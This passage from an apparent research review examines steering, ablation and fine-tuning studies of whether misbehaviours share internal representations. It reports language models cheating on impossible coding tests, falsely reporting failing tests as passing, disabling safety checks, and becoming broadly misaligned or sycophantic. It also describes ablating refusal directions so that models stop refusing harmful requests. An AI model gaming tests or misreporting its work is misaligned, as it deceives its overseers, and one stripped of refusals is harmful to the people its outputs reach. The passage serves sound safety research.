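The vectors v and v + βv₀ therefore have the same first-order effect for any number β, so infinitely many vectors steer equally well.

The algebra is correct, but J differs from prompt to prompt. For v and v + v₀ to match everywhere, Jv₀ must be zero, or nearly zero, for every prompt. To support this, Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that Llama-3.1-8B's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. They base that estimate on the spread of the activations, not on J, and a direction in which activations vary little could still change the output a great deal when an experimenter pushes along it. They acknowledge that they have not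 shown that the directions with little variation are the same ones that J maps to zero or nearly zero.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They steered each model with v, then with v plus a random unit vector perpendicular to v, and scored the replies with classifiers. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below their 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. With 50 random directions per trait, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. But in an experiment on different kinds of prompts, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers.

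Adding one small random vector is a weak test. In 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length one typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any particular direction, so it adds very little to any single variable the model uses, and v is still present in full. The replies would therefore hardly change even if v were the only direction that controlled the trait. The result does show that a steering vector can contain parts that play no role in the behaviour.

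To test whether v is replaceable, the experimenter looks for a vector that has no component along v but works as well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of reasoning, trained two vectors constrained to be perpendicular to the original, and neither worked as well. These two failures count against the idea that most directions are interchangeable, but they don't prove that no substitute exists.

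A small difference between two vectors' effects is also weak evidence that they are equivalent unless each has a large effect compared with no steering. If v makes replies 1.5 standard deviations more formal and the added vector changes that by 0.1, the two interventions are nearly equivalent. But if v changes formality by only 0.1 standard deviations, almost any two weak vectors would pass the test.

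Venkatesh and Kurapath's most surprising result comes from comparing two vectors for sentiment in Llama, the difference-in-means vector and the first principal component of the activations. Their cosine was −0.54, but the sentiment scores they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If both vectors made replies much more positive, this would be strong evidence that different internal changes can lead to the same behaviour. But the scores would be just as close if neither vector had much effect, and comparing the two vectors only with each other can't rule that out.

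Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the output scores do include a comparison with no steering. Here the perpendicular vector had the same length as v, and adding it to v shifted Qwen's scores by 85–105% as much as v itself had, and Llama's by 54–84%. They stress that these shifts were smaller than the shifts from replacing v with a random vector, with ratios of 0.47–0.73. But a replacement both removes v and adds another vector. If the two vectors have equal and unrelated effects on the scores, a replacement shifts the scores √2 times as much as an addition. The ratio would then be 0.71 even if Jv₀ is never zero, and Qwen's ratios were 0.67–0.73.

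### Two vectors that reduce cheating

Two studies of reward hacking in 27-billion-parameter Qwen models reduced cheating with vectors from quite different sources. Both used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues built a vector from the model's reasoning on these tasks by contrasting sentences in which it moved towards a hack with sentences in which it declined to hack. Without steering, the model cheated in 27% of coding runs. Subtracting a small amount of the vector cut this to 2% and raised honest submissions from 60% to 88%.

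Subtracting the same vector also reduced cheating outside coding, from 42% to 28% on written tasks from another dataset, with no increase in incoherent answers. Meek and colleagues didn't extract a vector from the written tasks, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated. They also didn't test a random vector, and they used six times the strength that had reduced cheating to 2% in coding.

They then steered the model while it wrote short stories in which the main character has something to lose by answering a question honestly. The character lied in 33% of unsteered stories. Adding the vector raised this to 56%, and subtracting it lowered it to 27%. The effect varied between stories. In one about a job interview, subtracting the vector at the same strength raised lying from 70% to 90%.

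This transfer could come from a disposition to cheat or from a representation of trickery as a topic. When Meek and colleagues decoded the vector into words, the top results included "trick" and "disguised". A model that writes about a dishonest character isn't itself deceiving anyone, so the stories don't distinguish between these two possibilities. Subtracting the vector also pushes the model towards ending its turn as well as towards honesty, because the sentences that declined to hack often came just before the model submitted its work.

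Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues built a vector without any examples of cheating (*Breaking Bad*, November 2026). They had models write stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data, and subtracted the average activation for tasks going well from the average for tasks going badly. On one impossible coding task, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of unsteered runs. Subtracting the vector reduced this to 39%. On another task, adding the vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

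These strengths changed how long the model kept trying honest fixes, but it still recognised that the tests were impossible to pass. Doubling the negative dose eliminated cheating, but the model then reported failing tests as passing in 13 of 20 runs, so the lack of cheating at that dose doesn't show that the model was more honest.

Comparison vectors give some evidence that the effect is specific. On the task where the model cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a vector for desperation reduced the rate to 64%, one for an impossible task reduced it to 80%, and one for nostalgia, which should be irrelevant, reduced it to 83%. Subtracting a random vector had no effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the "going badly" vector into a part that overlaps with 53 emotion directions and a remainder. With both scaled to equal length, subtracting the emotional part reduced cheating to 33%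 and subtracting the remainder reduced it to 70%.

The result is weaker in GPT-OSS-20B. Subtracting the vector lowered cheating on a different coding task from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random vectors lowered it further, to 0.7%. That random vector tripled the length of the model's output and raised honest solutions to 60%, so the model apparently cheated less because it worked longer. The other random vector left cheating at 18.7%.

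Given the two studies, different instances of cheating could share a disposition to cheat, a representation of trickery, or the state of a task going badly. A task going badly is a condition under which models cheat, but an honest model that keeps failing can be in the same state. In Qwen, 73% of the runs without cheating reached, at some point, the level of "going badly" at which other runs cheated.

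The "going badly" state probably does not explain all of the transfer Meek and colleagues found. Their vector contrasts hacking with declining to hack, and both kinds of sentence usually follow failed tests, so the subtraction should cancel much of that state. The written tasks also need only one answer, so no series of failures comes first. But the two studies used different versions of Qwen, and nobody has compared the two vectors in one model. A two-by-two dataset, in which tasks go well or badly and the model cheats or declines, would give separate vectors for the state and the choice.

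### Locating the variable that transmits the effect

With both vectors in one model, a mediation test could show how they are related. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect. The experimenter adds the "going badly" vector at an early layer and measures the increase in cheating, E. They then repeat the run, but at a later layer they reset the component along the hacking direction to its value without steering. If the remaining increase is E_held, the mediated share is

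1 − E_held / E

A share near 1 would suggest that the "going badly" state causes cheating through the hacking variable, while a share near 0 would suggest that it acts through some other path, which may join the hacking variable's path only near the output. The experimenter should also reset a comparison direction, because resetting any direction might weaken the effect. Every cause's effect on the output passes through the last layer, so a common mediator there is weak evidence of a shared disposition. A mediator in a middle layer that transmits the effects of vectors from several tasks would be much better evidence.

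Another way to detect a late route is to change how the model has to express its answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) kept the task the same but swapped the labels for its answers. Unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them, so part of that effect was tied to a particular output word and not to the idea of a correct answer. An equivalent test for Yap's agents would use scenarios in which asking the user requires running code.

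Mediation tests can go wrong when steering activates a path that the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions often push activations outside their natural range, and that the resulting behaviour can seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all test prompts, but some interventions switched them on, so Liu and Chen knew which successes depended on them.

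Measuring how far the altered activations were from natural ones did not identify those successes. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such measures had AUROCs of 0.21–0.46, below chance. Liu and Chen did better by limiting later units to their range in natural runs with the same answer and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. This scored 0.82–1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their range, but only 0.39–0.70 in the three larger models when every unit stayed within its range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, successful interventions almost never relied on out-of-range units.

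Smaller doses reduce this risk. In the runs where Qwen cheated, its "going badly" activation rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the size of the residual stream over the ten turns before the hack. A steering dose of 25%, roughly ten times that rise, cut cheating to 39%. As Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues acknowledge, natural variation along this direction probably explains only part of the cheating that occurs without steering. Steering by two or three percentage points, over enough runs to detect a small effect, would test changes of the size that occur naturally.

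Comparison vectors should match the target vector in structure as well as length. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* reports that in Qwen, the target vector had an effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector and 0.612–0.665 for three structured comparison vectors. The random vector alone would have made the effect look specific to the target. In Llama, the target's effect was 0.824 and no comparison vector exceeded 0.085. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues matched their random vector for Gemma-4-31B to the natural spread of the activations, and that vector did not significantly change cheating on the impossible tasks.

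## Removing a direction and seeing which tasks lose the behaviour

Steering can change a model's behaviour through a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Ablation removes a component already present in the activations, so it tests more directly whether a behaviour depends on a direction. The experimenter estimates a direction on one task, removes it while the model runs, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs in the other tasks. If all the tasks share that direction, the behaviour should become rarer in all of them.

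A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary if another direction also produces the behaviour, just as either of two lamps can light a room.

### How ablation results can mislead

A behaviour may disappear because the ablation has damaged the model in general. *From Behavior to Mechanism* checked for this in two runs of an experiment on derailed replies. Without ablation, 21 of 50 replies derailed in the first run and 23 of 50 in the second. Removing a random direction disturbed the model enough to change the text of 42 and 44 replies, but 19 and 23 still derailed. Removing the fitted direction reduced the number of derailed replies to 9 and 5.

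A behaviour may also survive because the model has a redundant copy of the variable. Suppose x and y both equal 1 when a request is harmful, and the model refuses if x + y is at least 1. Removing either one leaves a total of 1, so the model still refuses. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, found this kind of redundancy in two small models. Some sparse-autoencoder features that mattered for refusal became active only after the researchers removed other features. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features had almost no effect on refusal.

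The removal is sometimes incomplete. *Centered Ablation* (2026) proves that projecting out a direction removes the whole difference between two averages only if the direction is parallel to that difference. Even then, a difference can reappear when the model rescales each activation by its length.

Removing a single variable can also affect tasks unequally. Suppose a model refuses whenever one variable exceeds 1, and that variable is 4 in task A and 1.5 in task B. An imperfect ablation that halves it leaves 2 in task A and 0.75 in task B, so the model stops refusing only in task B. A graded measure, such as the probability of a refusal, would show that both tasks had lost half of the signal.

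### Choosing a control

A random direction is a weak control because it usually carries very little of the activation, on average 1/d of the squared length in d dimensions. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions accounted for 1.6–4.8% of the variance, against averages of 0.05–0.26% for 500 random ones. Removing a learned direction therefore takes out at least six times as much variance as removing an average random one, and might do more damage regardless of what the direction represents.

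A rank-matched control for removing a k-dimensional subspace removes k random dimensions at the same layers. It has the same weakness, since those dimensions carry only about k/d of the squared length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* removed a persona subspace during training and acknowledges that its rank-matched control can't separate the effect of removing that subspace from the effect of removing any subspace the model uses heavily.

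A better control removes the same share of the activation as the ablation being tested. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) did this for a vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B by rescaling what it subtracted along 20 random directions. Ablating the real direction had an effect of 15.2 percentage points, while the random directions averaged −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.6.

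But rescaling the control to match the real ablation can push the activation past zero along the random direction instead of just removing its component. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along the real direction and 0.15 along a random one. Ablating the real direction leaves 0, but subtracting 2 along the random direction leaves −1.85. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) avoids this by using sparse-autoencoder features. It adds features to the control set in random order until their combined contribution has about the same norm as that of the target features, so the control removes a similar amount of content present in the activation.

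### From one refusal direction to a cone

Researchers have used ablation to study refusal more than any other behaviour. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction by taking the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

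Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics mostly stayed within the margin of error, so general damage doesn't explain the result, although scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently. The ablation test used only harmful requests, so it couldn't show whether other kinds of refusal depend on the same direction. Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger. In one of their examples, adding it made a model decline to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

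Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which directions influenced refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations

λ_1 b_1 + … + λ_n b_n

where the vectors b are perpendicular and no λ is negative. As the number of dimensions grew, the least effective directions in the cone became much weaker.

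A cone could appear even if the model has only one refusal variable. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction r, and five mutually perpendicular vectors surround it at equal angles. Each has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with r, so adding any of them promotes refusal. But removing one takes away only a fifth of the signal along r. Ablating directions in the cones also suppressed refusal, which is harder to explain with r alone unless a small loss of signal is enough to stop a refusal.

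Wollschläger and colleagues then found that perpendicular directions do not always act independently, because removing one could weaken another in later layers. They therefore call two directions representationally independent only if removing either leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer. They searched for refusal directions that met this condition and found several, each independent of the earlier ones, although the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together reduced refusal further, while removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not.

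Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several mechanisms, but partly redundant copies of one variable could also have effects that add up. The ablation tests again used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether each direction matters for a different kind of refusal.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four cover requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities, leave out necessary information or have no definite answer.

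In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between the categories' directions were typically 0.4–0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same category had cosines of about 0.98, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

The similarities are harder to interpret, because 10 of the 11 categories used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the category averages and the harmless average were all perpendicular and equally long, subtracting the harmless average would give every pair of directions a cosine of 0.5, even if the categories had nothing in common. To find out how much of the similarity is due to refusal, one could compute directions for several kinds of harmless request against the same pool.

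Strong steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob, but the directions' effects can't differ much when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, refusals of harmless requests ranged from 38% to 82% across directions. They acknowledge that the near-identical trade-offs appear only at high strength.

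The directions also changed the reasons models gave for refusing. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat it as human, all 25 refusals cited its nature or abilities. With the direction for professional advice, all 25 cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the direction for requests that treat the model as human most often produced safety refusals.

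The categories differed more clearly under ablation. Joad and colleagues removed a direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on prompts that it had previously refused. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 0–15% in the seven safety and policy categories, but only to 34–45% in the other four. After ablation, Llama and Qwen-7B refused 11–49% of prompts in those four categories. These two models were also tested on the prompts that Gemma had refused, so it is unknown how much their refusal rates changed.

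Joad and colleagues infer that non-safety refusals rely on additional components. But removing the safety direction still eliminated more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so the categories are not fully separate. Some of the remaining refusals may also reflect what the model can do. A text-only model has to decline requests to transcribe a recording. A sensible reply to an incomplete request is to ask for the missing information, and the automatic judge counted some of these replies as refusals.

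Joad and colleagues also report that a direction estimated from all the categories suppressed refusal broadly. According to their summary, the three models stopped refusing 70–87% of the prompts they had previously refused. However, these figures match the best results from several ways of building a direction, and the Qwen figure comes from a direction built on a single safety dataset. Directions built by sampling the categories evenly removed only 35–46% of refusals on average. In Gemma, the most effective mixed direction removed 97% of refusals in the safety and policy categories but 41% in the others.

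Directions from single categories removed far fewer refusals in Gemma, where ten of the 11 removed under 5%. The test prompts came from all 11 categories, and the direction for incomplete requests removed no refusals, so it failed even in its own category. Joad and colleagues describe these results as poor transfer between categories, but an ablation test of transfer is only informative if the direction first works on its own task.

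### Why steering and ablation gave different answers

Suppose refusals in category B depend on B's own direction, and A's direction has a cosine of c with it. Steering B with A's direction has c times the effect of steering with B's own. If c is 0.5, doubling the strength makes up the difference. Ablating A's direction removes c² of B's signal, or 25% here, and the experimenter can't increase the strength of an ablation to compensate. Ablation therefore reveals differences that strong steering hides. A shared output route makes the steering and ablation results differ even more, as in Case 3 of the worked example, where transfer was perfect but ablation had no effect.

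The same geometry explains why a mixed direction works better than one from a single category. If n category directions all have length one and a cosine of c with each other, ablating their average removes this share of each category's signal:

(1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With 11 categories and a cosine of 0.5 between their directions, ablating the mixed direction removes 55% of each category's signal, more than twice the 25% removed by ablating another category's direction. Averaging gives the mixed direction a component along every category's direction, whether or not the model has a single refusal variable. Even with two completely separate mechanisms, ablating the average removes half of the signal from each. Broad suppression by a mixed direction therefore doesn't show that the model has a single refusal variable after all. It is some evidence against complete separation, because with 11 completely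 separate mechanisms the share removed would be only 9%.

### Shared and category-specific features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for what the categories have in common. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Depending on the layer, 878 to 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all 11 categories. The remaining features often matched a particular style or subject, such as "I don't understand" replies or legal disclaimers. They conclude that refusal has a shared core with category-specific additions.

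The size of this core is uncertain. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports that only about 91 features are active at a time in an autoencoder for the same model, so lists of 1,000 probably include many features that barely distinguish refusal from compliance. If many features tie at zero, sorting the ties in the same order would also make the lists overlap. The overlap among each category's top ten features would be more informative.

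Khindkar and Povarova removed features from Gemma-2-9B associated with refusing harmful requests and with refusing to answer questions about the model's own instructions.

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Questions about its instructions | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features changed neither rate. The results look like a double dissociation, but each percentage comes from only 10–20 prompts, and the classifier relied on characteristic phrases. When a judge model instead scored each reply's compliance from 0 to 5, removing the harm features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the other features raised compliance with questions about the instructions by only 0.20 points (95% confidence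 interval −0.15 to 0.55). Many formal refusals had become deflections, so this half of the dissociation may be mostly a change of wording.

Removing harm features in a late layer raised compliance by similar amounts for both kinds of request (0.75 and 0.65 points). Khindkar and Povarova interpret the differences between layers as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed a common refusal stage. But two detectors feeding a common stage would also produce selective effects in the middle of the network and similar effects near the output.

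### Removing directions repeatedly or in parts

An experimenter can look for further components of a disposition by repeatedly removing a direction and estimating the next, as Ying and colleagues did for truth, until no new direction affects the behaviour. To estimate the next direction, the experimenter has to train a probe or rerun the model with the first direction removed and measure later layers. Recomputing the difference-in-means vector on the same altered activations won't work, because removing the first vector leaves no difference between the averages. Rerunning the model also lets dormant features become active.

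If the directions removed at successive steps are redundant copies of one variable, all the tasks should be affected together. If they belong to separate mechanisms, different tasks should be affected at different steps. Damage accumulates as more dimensions are removed, so each step needs its own control that removes the same number of dimensions and the same share of the activation.

Another test removes only the shared part of a task's direction, or only the specific part. Averaging the directions from many tasks approximates the shared part, because the specific parts mostly cancel. If 11 directions have the form s + a_i, with s and all the a_i mutually perpendicular and equally long, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with s. The experimenter should leave the tested task out of the average, so that its specific part doesn't contribute. Projecting the average out of that task's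 own direction then leaves the specific part.

For task B in the worked example, with a perfect estimate of the shared part, the losses would be:

| Arrangement | Signal lost when the shared part is removed | Signal lost when the specific part is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | 100% | 0% |
| Shared core | 50% | 50% |
| Fully separate, or shared output route | 0% | 100% |

Removing both parts should eliminate the behaviour in every row. If the behaviour persists, the model probably has another copy of the variable, so a small drop in the behaviour after removing the shared part is no longer evidence against a shared representation.

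## What the breadth of fine-tuning side effects shows

Unlike steering and ablation, fine-tuning doesn't require the experimenter to choose a direction first. The experimenter trains a model on one narrow behaviour, such as giving bad advice about cars, and then measures behaviours that were absent from the training data. If a shared variable controls the trained behaviour and the others, many of the others should change too, whereas if the mechanisms are separate, most should not.

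### Insecure code and bad advice

Emergent misalignment is the best-known result of this kind. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In a control, they used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it as teaching material for a computer security class, and that model did not become broadly misaligned. The code alone therefore can't have caused the spread, and it mattered whether the user had asked for insecure code. Anthropic's experiments on cheating on coding tasks had a similar result.

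Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the effect well beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. It also wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on one set of answers, they asked it 44 unrelated questions. A grader model counted the answers that showed intent to harm or control people, or that promoted illegal or unethical acts.

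Training on any of the sets of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and training on correct answers never did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user needed money quickly.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and a grader rewards some of them. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or cars, and found misalignment in many of these cases. In its reasoning, the model sometimes took on another identity, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has. This is plausible, but training could just as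 easily draw on several existing ones at once.

### Other causes of a broad effect

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses for every task, so almost any training can disturb its behaviour on other tasks. The usual control is a second copy of the model, trained on good answers to the same questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built one training set from the highest-voted answers to chemistry questions on a public forum and another from the lowest-voted. Both sets made models broadly misaligned, but the lowest-voted answers did so more, and only that difference can be due to the quality of the answers.

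Good answers are an imperfect control because they are close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them may change the weights less. A closer match would be training on a harmless but equally unfamiliar habit, with a weight change of the same size. The source of the control data also matters. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, training on number sequences generated by a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 could cause misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

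General loss of quality is another possible cause. A damaged model gives odd answers, and a grader may mistake some of them for malice. Wang and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written text, including ordinary mathematics and code. Misalignment and incoherence rose together, but misalignment was below 1% for every dataset once they excluded models with too many incoherent answers. Experimenters should therefore set a limit on incoherence and test general ability.

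Training may also change little more than the tone. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues counted separately from misalignment. Experimenters can control for style by matching the tone and length of the good and bad training answers, and by adding tests in which tone can't affect the score, such as a choice between two actions. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but a difference in response length explained most of this effect. With lengths equalised, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

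Finally, a grader can count the same misbehaviour many times. If a model has only learned to recommend crimes, testing it on 44 questions that each invite a crime will make the change look broad. It helps to score different kinds of misbehaviour separately and to check the grader's ratings against people's. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's ratings of 200 answers with human ratings and found a correlation of only about 0.6.

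A test with a different scoring method is better still. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and the score on MASK, a separate test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the model with an honesty vector taken from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4% under one method, well above its original level, but 24.2% of answers were still misaligned. One variable probably isn't the only cause of both symptoms, although the result is compatible with a shared core.

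### Features that rise after training

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on the model before post-training. They measured each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much this activation rose across nine misaligned models. They then steered with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.

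The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activation after fine-tuning also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

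The autoencoder was not trained on the fine-tuned models, so the features it found must have existed before fine-tuning, and it could have missed anything that fine-tuning created. Wang and colleagues also ranked the features by their average rise in activation across all nine models, which favours finding a common cause.

The mix of bad behaviour depended on which of the ten features was used for steering. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts without causing more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. If a single variable were behind emergent misalignment, every feature should have produced much the same mix, perhaps at different strengths.

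The fine-tuned models differed from each other too. Those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of two sarcasm features, and training on subtly wrong advice increased the activation of a feature for understatement. No model's mix of misbehaviour matched that of any single feature.

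Fine-tuning seems to increase the activation of several related features, in proportions that depend on the data. The ten features' directions were more similar to each other than those of random features, but far from identical. The toxic persona feature may be the common part, with the others adding something specific to each dataset. Wang and colleagues call the evidence linking particular features to particular behaviours suggestive, and part of it comes from a single training run per dataset.

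Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the model trained on insecure code, this time on correct health advice, which left only 0.5% of its answers misaligned. But by the end of retraining, it still wrote insecure code more often than a model retrained on secure code. The health advice had mostly removed the broad misalignment while leaving more of the tendency to write insecure code.

### Replication in four open-weight models

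In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis in four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and another on good answers in the same field. The harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 16.7–35.0%, compared with at most 0.42% for the good ones. They then compared the two copies' features, so that changes caused by the subject matter would cancel out.

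Vetter and colleagues took the features that differed most and picked 126 whose descriptions seemed relevant. Steering with 25 of these produced coherent but misaligned answers. The strongest, "Harmful Jailbreak Persona" in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning. This feature responds to requests for an evil or uncensored assistant, so its strength is perhaps unsurprising. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest feature had less effect than fine-tuning.

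Vetter and colleagues included a baseline that Wang and colleagues' experiment lacked. In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features chosen at random from those that had risen most. At the best strength for each feature, the average misalignment rate was 0.06–0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features they had picked. Many features therefore rise along with misalignment without doing much to cause it. How far a feature had risen didn't predict how much misalignment steering with it produced.

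These results are also evidence against a single variable. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B produced different kinds of answer to the same prompt: a declaration that everyone should worship the speaker, a set of moral rules for men and women, and a call for mass mobilisation. Some features were sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. Adding the strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 caused misalignment, but subtracting them from the fine-tuned models did not reliably remove it.

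Restoring features that fine-tuning had suppressed also reduced misalignment. In Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical answers, adding back a feature for the assistant's role cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Misalignment in these models seems to have several internal causes and several remedies.

### Cheating at code

Side effects can also be too narrow for a general test of misalignment to detect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by changing, skipping or hard-coding tests. They also studied a model in the o3-mini family that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning because its grader didn't detect altered tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. For comparison, they used a GPT-4o trained on honest solutions and an o3-mini trained on the same tasks with a stricter grader.

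All four models scored 0% on the 44 questions. But both cheating models more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often disabled safety checks that got in the way of a goal. The cheating GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. An experimenter who used only the 44 questions would have concluded that cheating had no side effects.

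The toxic persona feature became more active in the cheating GPT-4o, though less so than in the broadly misaligned models. Wang and colleagues also found a feature that is active on conversations in which one character deceives another. Steering with this deception feature increased all three problems, whereas steering with the toxic persona feature did not increase confident answers without tools. A double dissociation between deception and malice would also require that steering with the deception feature leave the score on the 44 questions unchanged, but Wang and colleagues do not report that score.

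Training a model to cheat on coding tasks has also made it more sycophantic. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to exploit a reward model, which predicts the answers people will prefer. Training a model only to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although this training did not reward sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

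A shared disposition to exploit the grader would produce this transfer in both directions. But Beigi and colleagues compare these rates only with the model before reinforcement learning, so the increases include any general effect of that training. A third model learned to exploit the reward model's preference for long answers, and its rate of code gaming reached 22.6%. Long answers have little to do with dishonesty, so much of the 28.3% may not come from sycophancy in particular. A better comparison would be a model trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks it can't game, as with the stricter grader in the o3-mini experiment.

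Beigi and colleagues also trained detectors for each kind of exploit. These transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length (AUROCs of 0.75–0.77) but poorly to or from code gaming (0.55–0.62), even though training on code gaming had the strongest side effects. Because the detectors read the activations of the reward model, not those of the model that cheats, their poor transfer doesn't show that the cheating model has separate variables.

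### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not the adoption of an evil persona. They fine-tuned six models, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and tested them on 822 prompts. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The greater the distance, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. These figures come from the best layer in each model and averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

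A gradient like this doesn't rule out a single persona variable, because training might raise the variable more on prompts that resemble the training data. Li and colleagues point out that models prompted to be evil showed no consistent gradient. However, that instruction accompanies every question, while the effect of fine-tuning can depend on the question.

Their experiments on data format are harder to reconcile with one variable. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from training on medical advice and on financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of −0.04.

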